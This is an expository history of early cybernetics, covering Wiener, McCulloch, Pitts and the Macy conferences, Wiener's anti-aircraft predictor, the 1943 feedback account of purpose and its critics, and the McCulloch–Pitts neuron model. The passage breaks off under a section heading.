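# The Cybernetics Movement and Its Early Claims for a Mathematical Theory of Intelligence

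## Who the cyberneticians were and how they came together

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The mathematician Norbert Wiener and his colleagues named it after the Greek word for a steersman in the summer of 1947, when the work was already about five years old. It grew out of wartime engineering, brain physiology and mathematical logic. The cyberneticians thought that one body of mathematics would cover both the brain and the new computing machines, and some expected this to happen soon.

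That hope conflated the question of when scientists would have a theory, testable against real brains, of how the brain produces thought and behaviour with the question of when machines would do what brains do, whether or not anyone could explain how. Success with one would not necessarily bring success with the other.

### The people

Wiener (1894–1964) taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He earned his doctorate at Harvard at 18. According to Malapi-Nelson's *Merging the Natural with the Artificial* (2015), he had wanted to be a biologist but was too clumsy for the laboratory. During the war, he and the engineer Julian Bigelow worked on a device to predict the flight of aircraft for anti-aircraft guns.

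Arturo Rosenblueth, a Mexican physiologist at Harvard Medical School, ran a monthly dinner at which somebody read a paper on scientific method and the others criticised it thoroughly. Wiener attended regularly. Wiener (1948) writes in *Cybernetics* that the two men came to believe that the best opportunities in science lay between the established fields, and that only a team could exploit them. The mathematician on such a team would have to be able to understand and criticise a physiological experiment, though he would not need to perform one.

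Warren McCulloch (1898–1969), a psychiatrist and neurophysiologist, moved to Chicago in 1941 to build up a brain research group for the University of Illinois. There he met Walter Pitts, a largely self-taught logician of about 17. According to Malapi-Nelson, at 13 Pitts had written to Bertrand Russell to point out what he took to be a mistake in *Principia Mathematica*, and two years later he had fled a violent home in Detroit. In 1943 McCulloch and Pitts published a paper that treated networks of neurons as logical circuits.

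John von Neumann (1903–1957), a Hungarian-born mathematician at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, read that paper as he was becoming involved in designing electronic computers, and he drew on it for his own design. He was already famous, and his interest did much to bring computing into the group.

Two Englishmen had looser ties to the group. Alan Turing (1912–1954) had worked out the mathematical theory of computing machines before any electronic ones existed. He and Wiener discussed the basic ideas of cybernetics in 1947 at the National Physical Laboratory outside London. W. Ross Ashby, a psychiatrist at a hospital in Gloucestershire, built the homeostat in 1948, a machine that changed its own wiring until it was stable.

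### The ideas they shared

A neuron either sends a full-sized pulse down its fibre or sends nothing. A stronger stimulus may make it fire more often, but does not make each pulse bigger. Physiologists call this all-or-none firing. It appealed to mathematicians because a pulse or its absence can stand for 1 or 0, or for "true" or "false". Wiener compared the firing of a neuron to the choice of a binary digit, and the synapse, the junction where one neuron acts on another, to a switch that closes only when the right combination of signals arrives.

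The comparison assumes a digital machine, but there were also analogue machines. An analogue machine represents a number by a physical quantity, such as a voltage or the turn of a shaft, and gets its answer by measurement, so it can never be more accurate than its parts. A digital machine gets its answer by counting. It represents a number by a row of digits, each with only a few possible states, and adding digits makes it more accurate. In 1940 Wiener had urged Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed American wartime research, to make future computers digital, electronic and binary. Whether the brain was digital remained in dispute. Its pulses are all-or-none, but their rate and the chemistry around them vary smoothly.

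In 1936 Turing defined exactly what a computing machine is. His Turing machine is an imaginary device with an unlimited tape and a finite set of rules. At each step it reads one square of the tape, and the rules determine what it writes there, which way it moves and what state it enters next. Turing argued that such a device can carry out any calculation that a person could do by following rules. He also proved that a single "universal" machine can imitate any other, given that machine's rules on its tape. If thinking is rule-following of this sort, a machine can in principle do it, but the proof does not show that brains work this way.

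Information, as distinct from energy, was the idea that connected control to computing. In *Recollections of the Many Sources of Cybernetics*, McCulloch credits Bigelow with this idea. A pilot has to know the result of his last movement to make the next one, and it makes no difference whether that information reaches him as light, pressure or electric current. Similarly, the hand on a ship's wheel conveys an instruction but supplies almost none of the force that turns the rudder, which comes from steam.

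Wiener measured information in units of a single decision between two equally probable alternatives. Picking one message from *N* equally probable ones takes log₂ *N* units, so a choice among eight messages takes three. The number is the same whether a nerve, a telegraph wire or a set of levers carries the message. Negative feedback uses such information to bring a system closer to a goal, by returning part of its output to its input.

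### New York, 1942, and Princeton, 1945

The first meeting took place in May 1942, when the Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation, a New York charity that funded medical research, invited about twenty people to discuss "cerebral inhibition". The programme had two topics, hypnosis and the conditioned reflex. Frank Fremont-Smith, the foundation's medical officer, arranged the meeting, and the guests included McCulloch, the psychoanalyst Lawrence Kubie and the anthropologists Gregory Bateson and Margaret Mead.

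The talk people remembered was Rosenblueth's, on ideas he had worked out with Wiener and Bigelow. He proposed that goal-seeking in animals and in machines has the same explanation. A torpedo that steers by the noise of a ship and a body that holds its temperature steady both correct themselves by the results of what they have just done. The causes run in a circle, so the explanation doesn't require a future goal to act on the present. According to the American Society for Cybernetics' *The Coalescence of Cybernetics*, McCulloch and Bateson immediately saw how useful this could be in their own subjects. McCulloch began to press Fremont-Smith for another meeting, but the war delayed it for nearly four years.

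Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow published their argument in the same year as the McCulloch–Pitts paper. Asaro notes in *An historical essay on cybernetics* that historians often date the birth of the field to these two papers. Pitts moved to MIT that autumn to work with Wiener, who showed him vacuum tubes, the electronic switches of the day, and told him they were ideal for building his networks in hardware.

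The computer designers joined the group at a meeting in Princeton on 6 and 7 January 1945. The historian Sugimoto (杉本) found this date in the letters for *ウィーナーの「サイバネティクス」構想の変遷*, a Japanese study of how Wiener's plans changed. Wiener and McCulloch had both later placed the meeting in the winter of 1943–44, and many accounts have followed them. Wiener, von Neumann and Howard Aiken, who was building computers at Harvard, sent out the invitations in December 1944. They proposed to call the group the Teleological Society, teleology being the study of purpose. It would study how people and animals carry out purposes, and how mechanical and electrical devices could imitate them.

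Aiken himself could not come, and neither could Rosenblueth, who had taken a post in Mexico. Those present included Wiener, von Neumann, McCulloch, Pitts, the neurophysiologist Rafael Lorente de Nó, Herman Goldstine from the Army's computer project, and the statisticians Samuel Wilks and W. Edwards Deming. Five days later von Neumann circulated four lines of research:

- the filtering and prediction of signals
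- fast computing for statistical problems
- fast computing for differential equations
- neurology

Only the last was about brains. Wiener told Rosenblueth that the meeting had been a great success, but on the same day he complained to von Neumann that the list omitted the step from computing machines to machines that control something. The society never met again. Sugimoto attributes this to von Neumann refusing a post at MIT.

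McCulloch remembered one exercise at Princeton in detail. Someone asked him and Lorente de Nó, as the physiologists, to consider two hypothetical "black boxes" that the Allies had captured from the Germans. Each had terminals marked as inputs and outputs. The first had exploded when somebody opened it. The task was to find out what the second one did, and how.

Wiener, who had been snoring, got up and said that one could feed the box pure tones of every frequency in turn and record the output, but that it would be better to use white noise, a random signal that contains all frequencies at once. This works well for a device that responds smoothly to whatever it receives. McCulloch thought it would fail for a brain, and he saw from the face of a stranger across the room, who turned out to be von Neumann, that the stranger agreed. Parts of a nervous system respond only to particular patterns,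 which a random signal will hardly ever contain. For example, playing white noise to a man for a year would not reveal that he understands Spanish. Wiener and von Neumann argued it out and then went to lunch arm in arm.

McCulloch wrote this down some twenty-five years later and got the date wrong, so the wording is unreliable. But the reasoning is typical of the group. An engineer's problem and a physiologist's problem had become the same problem of inferring how a closed system works from its inputs and outputs.

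Wiener kept working on the problem, and his preface to the 1961 edition of *Cybernetics* describes a method. The experimenter sends the same noise into the unknown box and into a set of boxes whose circuits he knows. He multiplies the unknown box's output by each known box's output and averages the products over time. Each average determines how much the corresponding known box should contribute to a combined machine. The combined machine then behaves like the original, although Wiener says its internal structure may be vastly different. The method answers the first half of the Princeton question but not the second. Applied to a brain, it could produce a machine with the same capability without providing a theory of the brain.

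### The Macy conferences, 1946–1953

The conference series that made the group known began at the Beekman Hotel in New York on 8 and 9 March 1946, with McCulloch as chair. It brought together the Princeton mathematicians and physiologists and the psychologists and social scientists from the 1942 meeting. The American Society for Cybernetics' *The Macy Conferences* lists 21 regular members and one guest. McCulloch's rule was to include at least two people from each field, so that every speaker had a listener who knew his jargon.

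Von Neumann spoke first, on how electronic computers work and how vacuum tubes compare with neurons. Lorente de Nó followed with the electrical behaviour of nerve cells. In the afternoon Wiener contrasted the clockwork automata of the eighteenth century with modern ones, which have something like sense organs, and Rosenblueth gave examples from medicine. Sugimoto, who read the transcript, points out that von Neumann hardly mentioned purpose or feedback. In her view the meeting brought together two schools. Von Neumann's worked with discrete signals and logic, while Wiener's worked with continuous signals and statistics. Wiener responded by making communication their common subject, since a computer and a gun controller both handle messages.

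Elsewhere in the programme, McCulloch explained how networks of idealised neurons could carry out logic. Bateson asked whether a computer could learn, and whether it could learn to learn. The psychologist Heinrich Klüver said that his field had no good account of how the brain recognises a shape, and challenged the others to supply one. The physiologist Ralph Gerard objected that the brain works much more like an analogue machine than a digital one. The members agreed to meet again in October.

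Wiener describes this first conference as a set of instructive papers, but McCulloch says there were really no papers, because nobody could finish a sentence without being challenged, and that "the first five meetings were intolerable." Some people left in tears. The foundation published no proceedings until the sixth meeting, so the early discussions, which were the liveliest, survive mainly in memoirs, letters and McCulloch's summaries.

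| Conference | Who came and who did not | Among the subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd, October 1946 | Three new members, among them the animal psychologist Theodore Schneirla | Gestalt psychology (how people perceive whole forms); signals among army ants |
| 3rd, March 1947 | The psychologist Kurt Lewin had just died | Child psychiatry; how the visual cortex might recognise shapes |
| 4th, October 1947 | The Gestalt psychologist Wolfgang Köhler spoke | Whether perception is continuous or coded in discrete signals |
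| 5th, spring 1948 | The biophysicist Max Delbrück came once | Language; order and chaos; pecking order in chickens |
| 6th, March 1949 | Heinz von Foerster joined as editor; von Neumann sent a message | Numbers of neurons; memory |
| 7th, March 1950 | Claude Shannon, founder of information theory, was a guest | Analogue or digital brains; redundancy in printed English |
| 8th, March 1951 | Wiener and von Neumann had stopped coming | Information and meaning; decision theory |
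| 9th, March 1952 | Ashby's only appearance | The homeostat; chess-playing machines; humour |
| 10th, April 1953, at Princeton | The physiologist W. Grey Walter was a guest | Recognition of shapes and chords; McCulloch's summing-up |

Brains and computers were the largest single theme of the discussions, though the subjects ranged widely. The historian Jean-Pierre Dupuy sorted the discussions into 54 units, and the American Society for Cybernetics reports that 17 of them concerned a logical machine as a model of both brain and computer. Human and social communication came next with 11, and at most five concerned robot-like machines.

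Von Neumann wanted someone in the group who worked on heredity and proposed Delbrück, who came as a visitor and later called the meeting he attended "vacuous in the extreme and positively inane." The members continued for years to argue about whether the brain was analogue or digital. When Gerard raised the question again in 1950, Bateson had to ask what "analogue" and "digital" meant.

### Wiener's book

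In the spring of 1947 Wiener attended a mathematical conference in Nancy, and on that trip a Paris publisher asked him for a book. *Cybernetics* appeared on 22 October 1948, according to *A serendipity of mavericks* (Williams, 2024). Much of the book was familiar to people who had been at the meetings. For everyone else, it named the movement, gave its history, and set out in one place the statistical theory of messages, which Wiener had first written up in a secret wartime report. Some chapters were full of equations, while others discussed computing machines and the nervous system, the recognition of shapes, mental illness and society.

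In *Cybernetics*, Wiener was more cautious about applying his ideas to society than many of the book's admirers were. Bateson and Mead had urged him to focus on social and economic problems, but he declined in the book because his mathematics needed long runs of data gathered under steady conditions. In economics, for example, each major invention changes the conditions.

When McCulloch looked through the proofs of Wiener's *Cybernetics* at a Macy meeting, the two men discussed how many people would read it and, by McCulloch's account, both "underestimated grossly". He later called it a best seller. That is a friend's description rather than a sales figure, but other evidence also suggests that the book and its ideas spread widely. By the 1950 conference, Gerard was complaining of inflated claims and of publicity in magazines such as *Time*. In 1961 Wiener wrote that his once-shocking ideas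 were now so familiar to engineers that the book might seem "trite and commonplace" to them. The conferences also took their name from the book. In 1949 von Foerster, who had just joined and found the existing title unmanageable, proposed calling them "cybernetics". The others agreed enthusiastically, and Wiener left the room to hide his tears.

### London and Paris

Britain had its own circle, the Ratio Club. John Bates, a neurologist at the National Hospital for Nervous Diseases in London, founded it in the summer of 1949 as a small dining club for physiologists, engineers and mathematicians. In *Grey Walter's Anticipatory Tortoises*, Boden quotes its letter of invitation, which referred to "people who had Wiener's ideas before Wiener's book appeared". The boast had some truth in it, since Bates and the psychologist Kenneth Craik had worked on the control of gun turrets during the war.

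McCulloch gave the Ratio Club's opening talk on 14 September. Grey Walter was a member from the start. Ashby wrote in his journal that the club admitted only young people and no professors, and wondered how he had got in (quoted in Husbands and Holland, *The Ratio Club*). Eight days after the first meeting, Bates wrote to invite Turing, who replied that he was "honoured" (Wellcome Library, 2012, from Bates's papers).

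The club met several times a year until 1955 and held a last reunion in 1958. It focused more on the brain than the Macy group did. Holland and Husbands (2011) write in *The origins of British cybernetics* that the club's influence spread through its members, whereas the later Macy conferences influenced readers through their published transcripts.

The Americans and the British met in Paris from 8 to 13 January 1951, at a conference on calculating machines and human thought. Louis Couffignal, who led the French state's digital computing laboratory, organised it with some money from the Rockefeller Foundation. *Thinking about Machines and Thinking* (Brock, 2021) describes a participant's annotated list of 259 names, of which 184 were French, 40 British and five American. The first two days covered new computers, the next two the mathematics they could do, and the last two logic and the nervous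 system. McCulloch told the audience that "brains are calculating machines, but man-made calculating machines are not yet brains." Ashby presented the homeostat, and Grey Walter showed his "tortoises", small wheeled robots that responded to light. Wiener spoke on machines and the perception of form.

Little came of this meeting, though it should have been the most productive of them all. Carpenter (2018), in *A Meeting that Missed its Mark*, blames muddled aims, the language barrier and above all a failure to see the importance of the stored-program computer. Such a machine, the practical form of Turing's universal machine, keeps its instructions in the same memory as its data, so it can take on a new task without new wiring. Maurice Wilkes of Cambridge described his experience of running one, but the proceedings record no discussion of his talk. Couffignal was building a computer with almost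 no memory. Carpenter admits to having the benefit of hindsight, but only a few months earlier Turing had published an article on whether machines can think, and none of the speakers took it up. Turing did not attend. He had turned to the mathematics of biological growth and was waiting for Manchester University's new computer to arrive.

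## Purpose explained as negative feedback

The cyberneticians' first claim was that behaviour such as a cat chasing a mouse, or a man reaching for a glass, is purposeful because negative feedback controls it. The idea came out of work on a weapon that the army never used, and Rosenblueth presented it in New York in 1942.

### The anti-aircraft predictor

A shell could take 20 seconds to reach a high-flying aircraft, which might travel two miles in that time, so the gunner had to aim ahead of it. The standard method assumed straight flight. It multiplied the aircraft's velocity by the shell's time of flight and added the result to its present position. In *Statistical Method of Prediction in Fire Control*, his final report to the government, Wiener (1942) explains that this was not good enough because no pilot flies perfectly straight and the people tracking him make mistakes. An error of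 five yards per second in the estimated speed becomes a miss of 100 yards after 20 seconds.

Wiener first looked for a circuit that would approximate a pure shift forward in time. He tested the idea on Bush's differential analyser, an analogue calculating machine, using paths made of straight segments. Settings that predicted well along a straight stretch overshot enormously at each corner, and more stable settings hardly predicted at all. He concluded that he needed the best compromise between accuracy and stability, and a numerical measure of how bad a prediction was.

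He chose the mean squared error. For positions measured once a second, with a lead of 20 seconds, it is:

E = average over t of [ x(t + 20) − Σₖ wₖ·x(t − k) ]², with k running from 0 to 10

Here x(t) is one coordinate of the aircraft's position at second t. The prediction is the sum of the present position and the ten before it, each multiplied by a weight wₖ. The expression in square brackets is the prediction error. Squaring it makes an overshoot and an undershoot of the same size count equally. The best filter is the set of weights that minimizes E.

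Calculus then gives one linear equation for each weight:

Σₖ wₖ·R(j − k) = R(j + 20), for j = 0, 1, …, 10

R(n) is the autocorrelation at lag n, the average product of the signal's value at one moment and its value n seconds later. These averages come from flight records, so nobody has to guess what the pilot intends. In the test, Wiener applied the method to the changes in position from each second to the next. He filtered out the quicker wobbles, which he attributed to tracking errors. The method depends on the averages staying much the same from one flight to another, and he called that a question of fact. Andrei Kolmogorov had found an essentially similar method in Russia somewhat earlier, without Wiener's knowledge.

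Wiener knew that the mean squared error was a poor substitute for what the army cared about, which was hits. He reckoned that a burst more than 100 yards from the aircraft was as useless as one a mile away, but the squared error is far larger for the second. Any burst within about 40 yards would destroy the aircraft, so reducing the error further had no benefit. He used the squared error because he had found no mathematically manageable way to treat the real problem.

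Bigelow built a simulator to test the method. An operator chased a moving spot of light along a wall with a second spot, using a control that responded late and felt wrong, so nobody could follow the first spot accurately. The predictor did very well on these tracks. Malapi-Nelson quotes the diary of George Stibitz, who visited for the government and found the predictor's performance with a one-second lead "positively uncanny". Each operator behaved consistently, but the operators shared no common pattern.

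Real aircraft were harder to predict. The army supplied records of two test flights, numbers 303 and 304. Wiener's method did barely better on flight 303, and slightly worse on flight 304, than a simpler predictor by Hendrik Bode of Bell Laboratories, which used no statistics of past flights. The result on flight 303 is weak evidence for Wiener's method, because he had derived its weights from the record of that flight. According to the summary of his report, using 10 seconds of past data to predict 20 seconds ahead gave no substantial improvement over Bode's "memory point" method.

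The army chose the Bell system, which would be available sooner. The physicist Freeman Dyson, writing in The New York Review of Books, doubts that the choice had much effect on the war. In his view, neither system could bring down aircraft reliably until 1944, when shells got proximity fuses, which used radar to make them explode near the target.

The predictor had little success in predicting pilots, but Wiener and Bigelow came away with a way of describing them. They had to fit the pilot, the aircraft, the gunner and the gun into one calculation, and they chose mechanical terms for all four because they understood machines better than minds. They wrote that a pilot trying to hold a course "behaves like a servo-mechanism", a machine that uses its own error to steer itself. At that stage the comparison was a convenience for the calculation. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces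 the more general claim of 1943 to this work.

### The argument of 1943

Engineers had long used negative feedback without calling it purpose. In a steam engine's governor, two spinning balls swing outward as the engine speeds up, and a linkage then lets in less steam. *Datum for its Own Annihilation* (Mindell, 1996) takes its title from George Philbrick, a wartime engineer who wrote of tracking a target that "the alignment error serves as datum for its own annihilation".

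Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, proposed that purpose in animals is negative feedback. They studied only an object's inputs and outputs, not its internal structure. They defined behaviour as any change of an object with respect to its surroundings, then divided it into successively narrower classes. Each row of this table divides the "yes" class of the row above.

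| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Does the object supply the energy for its own output? | Active: a cat running | Passive: a thrown stone, a soaring bird |
| Can one interpret the behaviour as directed to a goal? | Purposeful: a homing torpedo | Purposeless: a roulette wheel |
| Do signals from the goal correct it on the way? | Feedback, or "teleological": a homing torpedo | Non-feedback: a snake striking at a frog |
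| Does it aim at where the goal will be? | Predictive: a cat cutting off a mouse | Non-predictive: an amoeba following a stimulus |

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" ranks predictions by order. A cat chasing a mouse makes a first-order prediction, because it predicts only the mouse's path. A boy throwing a stone at a moving target makes a second-order prediction, because he must predict the paths of both the target and the stone. The paper classifies a clock as not purposeful, even though it was designed for a purpose, because its movement does not tend toward a final state.

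Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Behaviour is purposeful if one can interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object has a definite correlation, in space or time, with some other object or event.
2. Purpose is a physiological fact in voluntary action. A man who decides to drink selects the purpose, and the muscle movements follow automatically.
3. To attain a goal, an object needs signals from the goal at some time to direct its behaviour.
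4. Signals that restrain an output which would otherwise go past the goal are negative feedback.
5. So purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback.
6. Some machines, such as the homing torpedo, have feedback of this kind built in.
7. So one analysis of purpose covers both machines and living things.

The step to the fifth line is shaky, as the table shows. The snake strikes too fast for its eyes to correct the movement, yet the authors class the strike as purposeful. The snake could still fit the claim if seeing the frog beforehand counts as a signal "at some time". But the authors also mention a machine set to run into a lamp although it cannot sense light, and that machine never gets a signal from the lamp.

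A second gap is that the argument shows at most that purpose requires feedback, while the paper became famous for claiming that purpose is feedback. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" reaches this stronger claim by definition, reserving the word "teleological" for behaviour controlled by its own error. Evidence cannot show a definition to be false, but it could refute the physiological claim that animals steer by their errors when we would ordinarily call them purposeful.

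Rosenblueth and colleagues wrote that purposefulness, as they defined it, is independent of causality, "initial or final". They thought teleology had a bad name because it implied a cause that comes after its effect, and they wanted to keep the idea of purpose without that implication. This is evidence against Malapi-Nelson's reading of their paper as a call to revive Aristotle's final causes.

### When the correction comes too late

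The physiological claim does have a testable side, because feedback fails in a characteristic way. Let x(t) be the error at step t, say the distance of a hand to the left or right of a glass, and suppose that each correction uses the error from one step earlier:

x(t + 1) = x(t) − g·x(t − 1)

The number g is the strength of the correction. If the error is 1 at the first two steps, it continues like this:

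| Strength g | Error at successive steps |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 1, 0.5, 0, −0.25, −0.25, −0.125, 0 |
| 1 | 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 1, 1 |
| 1.5 | 1, 1, −0.5, −2, −1.25, 1.75, 3.63, 1 |

In the middle row, the hand is exactly on target at the third step, but the next correction is still based on the old error of 1 and carries the hand past the target to −1. The same thing then happens in reverse, and the pattern repeats every six steps.

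Trying a solution of the form x(t) = λᵗ gives the general rule, λ² − λ + g = 0. For g between 0 and ¼, both roots are real and lie between 0 and 1, so the error shrinks without a lasting swing. Above ¼, the roots are complex with magnitude √g, so the error oscillates and its swings change by a factor of √g at each step. The swings die away for g below 1, persist at g = 1 and grow for g above 1.

The delay causes the instability. If the correction used the current error, the rule would be x(t + 1) = (1 − g)·x(t). Then g = 1 would remove the whole error in one step, and even with g = 1.5 the error would die out. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe the instability as negative feedback that becomes positive at certain frequencies. Here that frequency is one cycle every six steps. An error that swings at this rate returns through the loop in phase with itself and g times as large, so a strong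 correction adds to the swing it should cancel.

Wiener and Bigelow asked Rosenblueth whether the nervous system ever failed like this. He recognised it as purpose tremor, which occurs in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain. Such a patient shows no obvious disturbance at rest, but when he tries to carry a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings from side to side, more widely as the glass gets closer, and the water spills. The three men found the likeness so vivid that they suggested the cerebellum controls the feedback in purposeful movement.

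This is better evidence than a loose analogy. If the brain sent the muscles a fixed list of orders, one might expect damage to make movements weak or misdirected, but one would have no particular reason to expect a widening swing that appears only when the patient aims at something. Still, the authors judged the likeness by eye and reported no measurement of the delay or strength of correction in any patient. Tremor could also have other causes.

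### Three hard cases

A thermostat turns the heating on when a room is colder than the setting and off when it is warmer, so its error controls it. Under the 1943 scheme, this behaviour is purposeful only if the thermostat and boiler are treated as one object. Purposeful behaviour in the scheme is a kind of active behaviour, in which the object itself supplies energy, and a thermostat supplies none of the heat. By itself it is passive, like a soaring bird, which controls energy from outside.

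If purpose is negative feedback, a toilet cistern is also purposeful, provided the water supply counts as part of it. *The Things We Do* compares the cistern with the water clock of the ancient inventor Ktesibios, who had to keep the water in a vessel at a constant level so that it would flow out steadily. Some readers will take the cistern as a refutation of the definition. Rosenblueth and colleagues could reply that purpose comes in very simple forms, and that a cat's purpose is a more elaborate one.

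A prospector who searches for gold in a valley that has none is clearly acting with a purpose, but no signals can reach him from gold that isn't there. His search is a counterexample to the claim that purposeful behaviour requires signals from the goal. The obvious repair is to place the goal inside the searcher, as a standard against which he compares what he finds. A thermostat works this way, since it can be set to a temperature that the room has never had.

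Later control theorists made this correction. Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, blamed several blunders for delaying the revolution that cybernetics had seemed to promise psychology, including the failure to describe control from the point of view of the controlling system. Yin, in *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*, likewise treats an organism as a collection of feedback systems that control their own perceptual inputs. An account of purpose can then no longer ignore the object's internal structure. A standard inside the prospector is part of that structure, and finding it requires a theory of the brain as well as a record of his behaviour.

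A torpedo that runs out of fuel and sinks before reaching its goal still fits the definition, which requires only that behaviour be directed to a goal. An observer cannot identify that goal from where the torpedo sank, so he needs an experiment. If the torpedo turned whenever the ship turned, the ship was its goal. Regulation is harder to fit to the definition, because a body that holds its temperature steady never arrives at a "final condition". Its goal has to be a state that it keeps returning to.

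### Taylor's objections

The philosopher Richard Taylor criticized the 1943 paper's definitions after Wiener's book had made the paper important. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, Taylor (1950) pointed out that if behaviour is any change with respect to the surroundings, a perfectly still object "behaves" whenever things move around it. He also complained that the paper defined a goal in terms of "correlation" without defining that word. In the ordinary sense, two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relation, so a falling stone is correlated with the ground it lands on. More broadly, he worried that nobody can identify the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly bringing in human purposes.

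Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor in the same year, with some irritation, in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*. They wrote that he seemed to "emphatically object" to almost everything in their earlier paper, and that he had weakened his criticisms by offering no conception of purpose of his own. In one of their examples, a car controlled by either a human driver or a mechanism chases a man. By their standard the chase is purposeful in both cases, because that standard depends only on what the car does.

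Taylor granted that he should have stated his own view, but denied that the omission weakened his criticisms. The view he then gave relied on belief and desire. He added that in 1917 the philosopher R. B. Perry had put forward virtually the same thesis as theirs, even using the thermostat and the steam-engine governor as examples.

The objection about still objects seems easy to answer, because the authors confine purpose to active behaviour. The objection about identifying goals is harder. An observer who sees the car turn when the man turns can establish that it is following him, but not whether the driver means to run him over or return his wallet. Feedback may be enough to predict the chase. Predicting what the driver will do on reaching the man requires something more like Taylor's beliefs and desires, or at least an account of the inner machinery that plays the same role.

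### What feedback explained

The idea worked best in physiology. In *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, McCulloch traced it to the physiologist Walter Cannon's work on homeostasis, the way a body keeps its internal conditions steady. Cannon was Rosenblueth's senior collaborator. The engineers added an account of when such regulation works and when it breaks down.

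The clearest success was the explanation of clonus, in which a muscle contracts again and again. A stretched muscle normally resists the stretch by contracting, through a loop that passes through the spinal cord. In *Summary of the Points of Agreement Reached in the Previous Nine Conferences*, McCulloch told the last Macy conference that when inhibiting signals fail or the loop responds too strongly, the feedback turns positive, muscle tone rises and the contractions begin. Rosenblueth, Pitts and Wiener had analysed clonus quantitatively, which nobody had done for purpose tremor in 1943.

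Posture and movement are more complicated because they involve many loops at once. Loops that are stable separately can be unstable when joined. The system can become stable again by adding up a portion of each loop's returning signal and subtracting the total from one or more of the controllers. McCulloch reported that the nervous system contains such an arrangement, which the Russian physiologist Ivan Sechenov had found in 1865. Wiener had meanwhile compared the cerebellum with the controls of gun turrets and cranes, which calculate in advance the orders needed to bring a heavy mass to rest in the right place. His comparison implies that the cerebellum helps to predict movement as well as correct it.

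McCulloch admitted that the nervous circuits controlling position and motion were "extremely nonlinear", and that no simple general mathematics would handle them. In a linear system, doubling the input doubles the output, and the response to two signals together is the sum of the responses to each. An engineer can therefore split any signal into pure oscillations, work out what happens to each and add up the results. Linearity is also why a single number, g, determines the behavior in the example of the hand and the glass. An all-or-none neuron is not linear, because half of the stimulus needed to fire it produces no impulse.

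Nonlinearity changes the predictions too. With g above 1, the hand in the example swings wider forever, but a real arm can pull only so hard. McCulloch noted that runaway growth stops if the response weakens as the signal gets larger, so a real arm should settle into a steady shake. By 1961 Wiener conceded that the simple feedbacks that had first attracted scientists were "far less simple and far less linear" than they had looked. He compared attempts to extend linear methods to nonlinear equipment with the last stages of Ptolemy's astronomy, when astronomers kept adding epicycles. The principle of feedback survived, but scientists could no longer simply apply the equations for a gun turret to a brain.

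### What it left out

Feedback explains how a system reaches a goal, but not where the goal comes from. In a servomechanism, as McCulloch defined it, signals from some other source determine the goal. For a gun, that source is the gunner, but an animal has no such operator. Cannon had observed that the value a body seeks can shift with the demands on it, but this leaves open what shifts the value and where that mechanism gets its own goal. Philosophers of biology still discuss the problem, and *Organisms as Agents* (Nahas, 2025) has a chapter on why cybernetics fails to give a naturalistic account of purpose.

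Animals also have several goals at once. The psychiatrists at the Macy meetings wanted a common measure for human desires, as economists have in prices. McCulloch answered with an imaginary organism of six neurons, wired as three linked feedback loops. It can prefer A to B and B to C, yet prefer C to A. Each loop works well, but no common measure could rank the three goals.

Escape was another difficulty. An animal approaching food keeps it near the centre of its field of view and corrects its course, but a fleeing animal has nothing to centre on. McCulloch thought it could not learn in the same way, so its behaviour might easily become stereotyped.

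Despite this, the members applied feedback to market prices, arms races and quarrels between roosters. They eventually grew so tired of these far-flung uses that they agreed to try to drop the subject for the rest of one conference.

Planning was a more serious omission. The closest the 1943 paper comes to it is ranking predictions by order and suggesting that people may be capable of much higher orders than other mammals. But predicting a path is different from choosing one. If a long fence separates a dog from its food, the dog must first move away from the food to get around the fence. A controller that only reduces the distance to the food will leave the dog standing at the fence. Something has to set the end of the fence as a temporary goal, and the theory did not describe what would do this.

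The feedback account had even less to offer on language. Rosenblueth and colleagues gave writing a Sanskrit–Mandarin dictionary as an example of something no machine could yet do. The Macy members generally agreed that people almost never say anything unless they want somebody to do something about it. That makes speaking a purposeful act, with a listener's response as its goal, but it doesn't explain how the listener understands the words.

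## Thought explained as logic in a network of neurons

The cyberneticians' second and strongest claim was about reasoning. Feedback explains how a hand finds a glass, but not how somebody works out that the glass must be in the kitchen. In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, McCulloch and Pitts (1943) described an idealised network of neurons that carries out logic, and concluded that the mind had a mechanism.

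McCulloch had been looking for something like this since 1917, when he told a college teacher that he wanted to know what a number is and what it is about people that lets them know numbers. He thought mathematicians had answered the first question. *(Physio)logical Circuits* (Abraham, 2002) describes how he approached the second. He imagined a smallest mental event, the "psychon", which either happens or does not, and which implies that its cause has happened. Around 1929 it occurred to him that a neuron's all-or-none pulse fits this description.

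McCulloch then got stuck on closed loops of neurons, in which an event seems to be one of its own causes. Pitts could handle loops because he had been analysing circuits of nerve fibres in Chicago with Nicolas Rashevsky, a physicist who wanted to build mathematical biology like physics, starting from models known to be too simple. Piccinini (2004), in *The First Computational Theory of Mind and Brain*, points out that Rashevsky's group already had a mathematics of neural networks. McCulloch and Pitts added logic and Turing's theory of computation.

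### The firing rule

McCulloch and Pitts made five assumptions:

- A neuron fires fully or not at all.
- It fires when a fixed number of its excitatory synapses are active within a very short period, whatever the neuron has done before.
- The only delay that matters is the delay at the synapse, a little over half a millisecond.
- One active inhibitory synapse is enough to stop the neuron from firing at that moment.
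- The wiring never changes.

The assumption about delay lets time advance in equal steps, the same for every neuron. The other assumptions then reduce to the rule that a neuron with threshold θ fires at time t + 1 if at least θ of its excitatory inputs fired at time t and none of its inhibitory inputs did.

McCulloch and Pitts knew that real neurons break these rules. A neuron that has just fired is harder to excite for a while, inhibition may only raise the threshold, and learning changes the connections. They argued that for any net with one of these complications, another net that obeys the simple rules can give the same results, though perhaps a few steps later.

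A neuron with two excitatory inputs, A and B, computes "A or B" if its threshold is 1 and "A and B" if its threshold is 2. If A excites it, B inhibits it, and its threshold is 1, it computes "A and not B".

### What a net without loops can do

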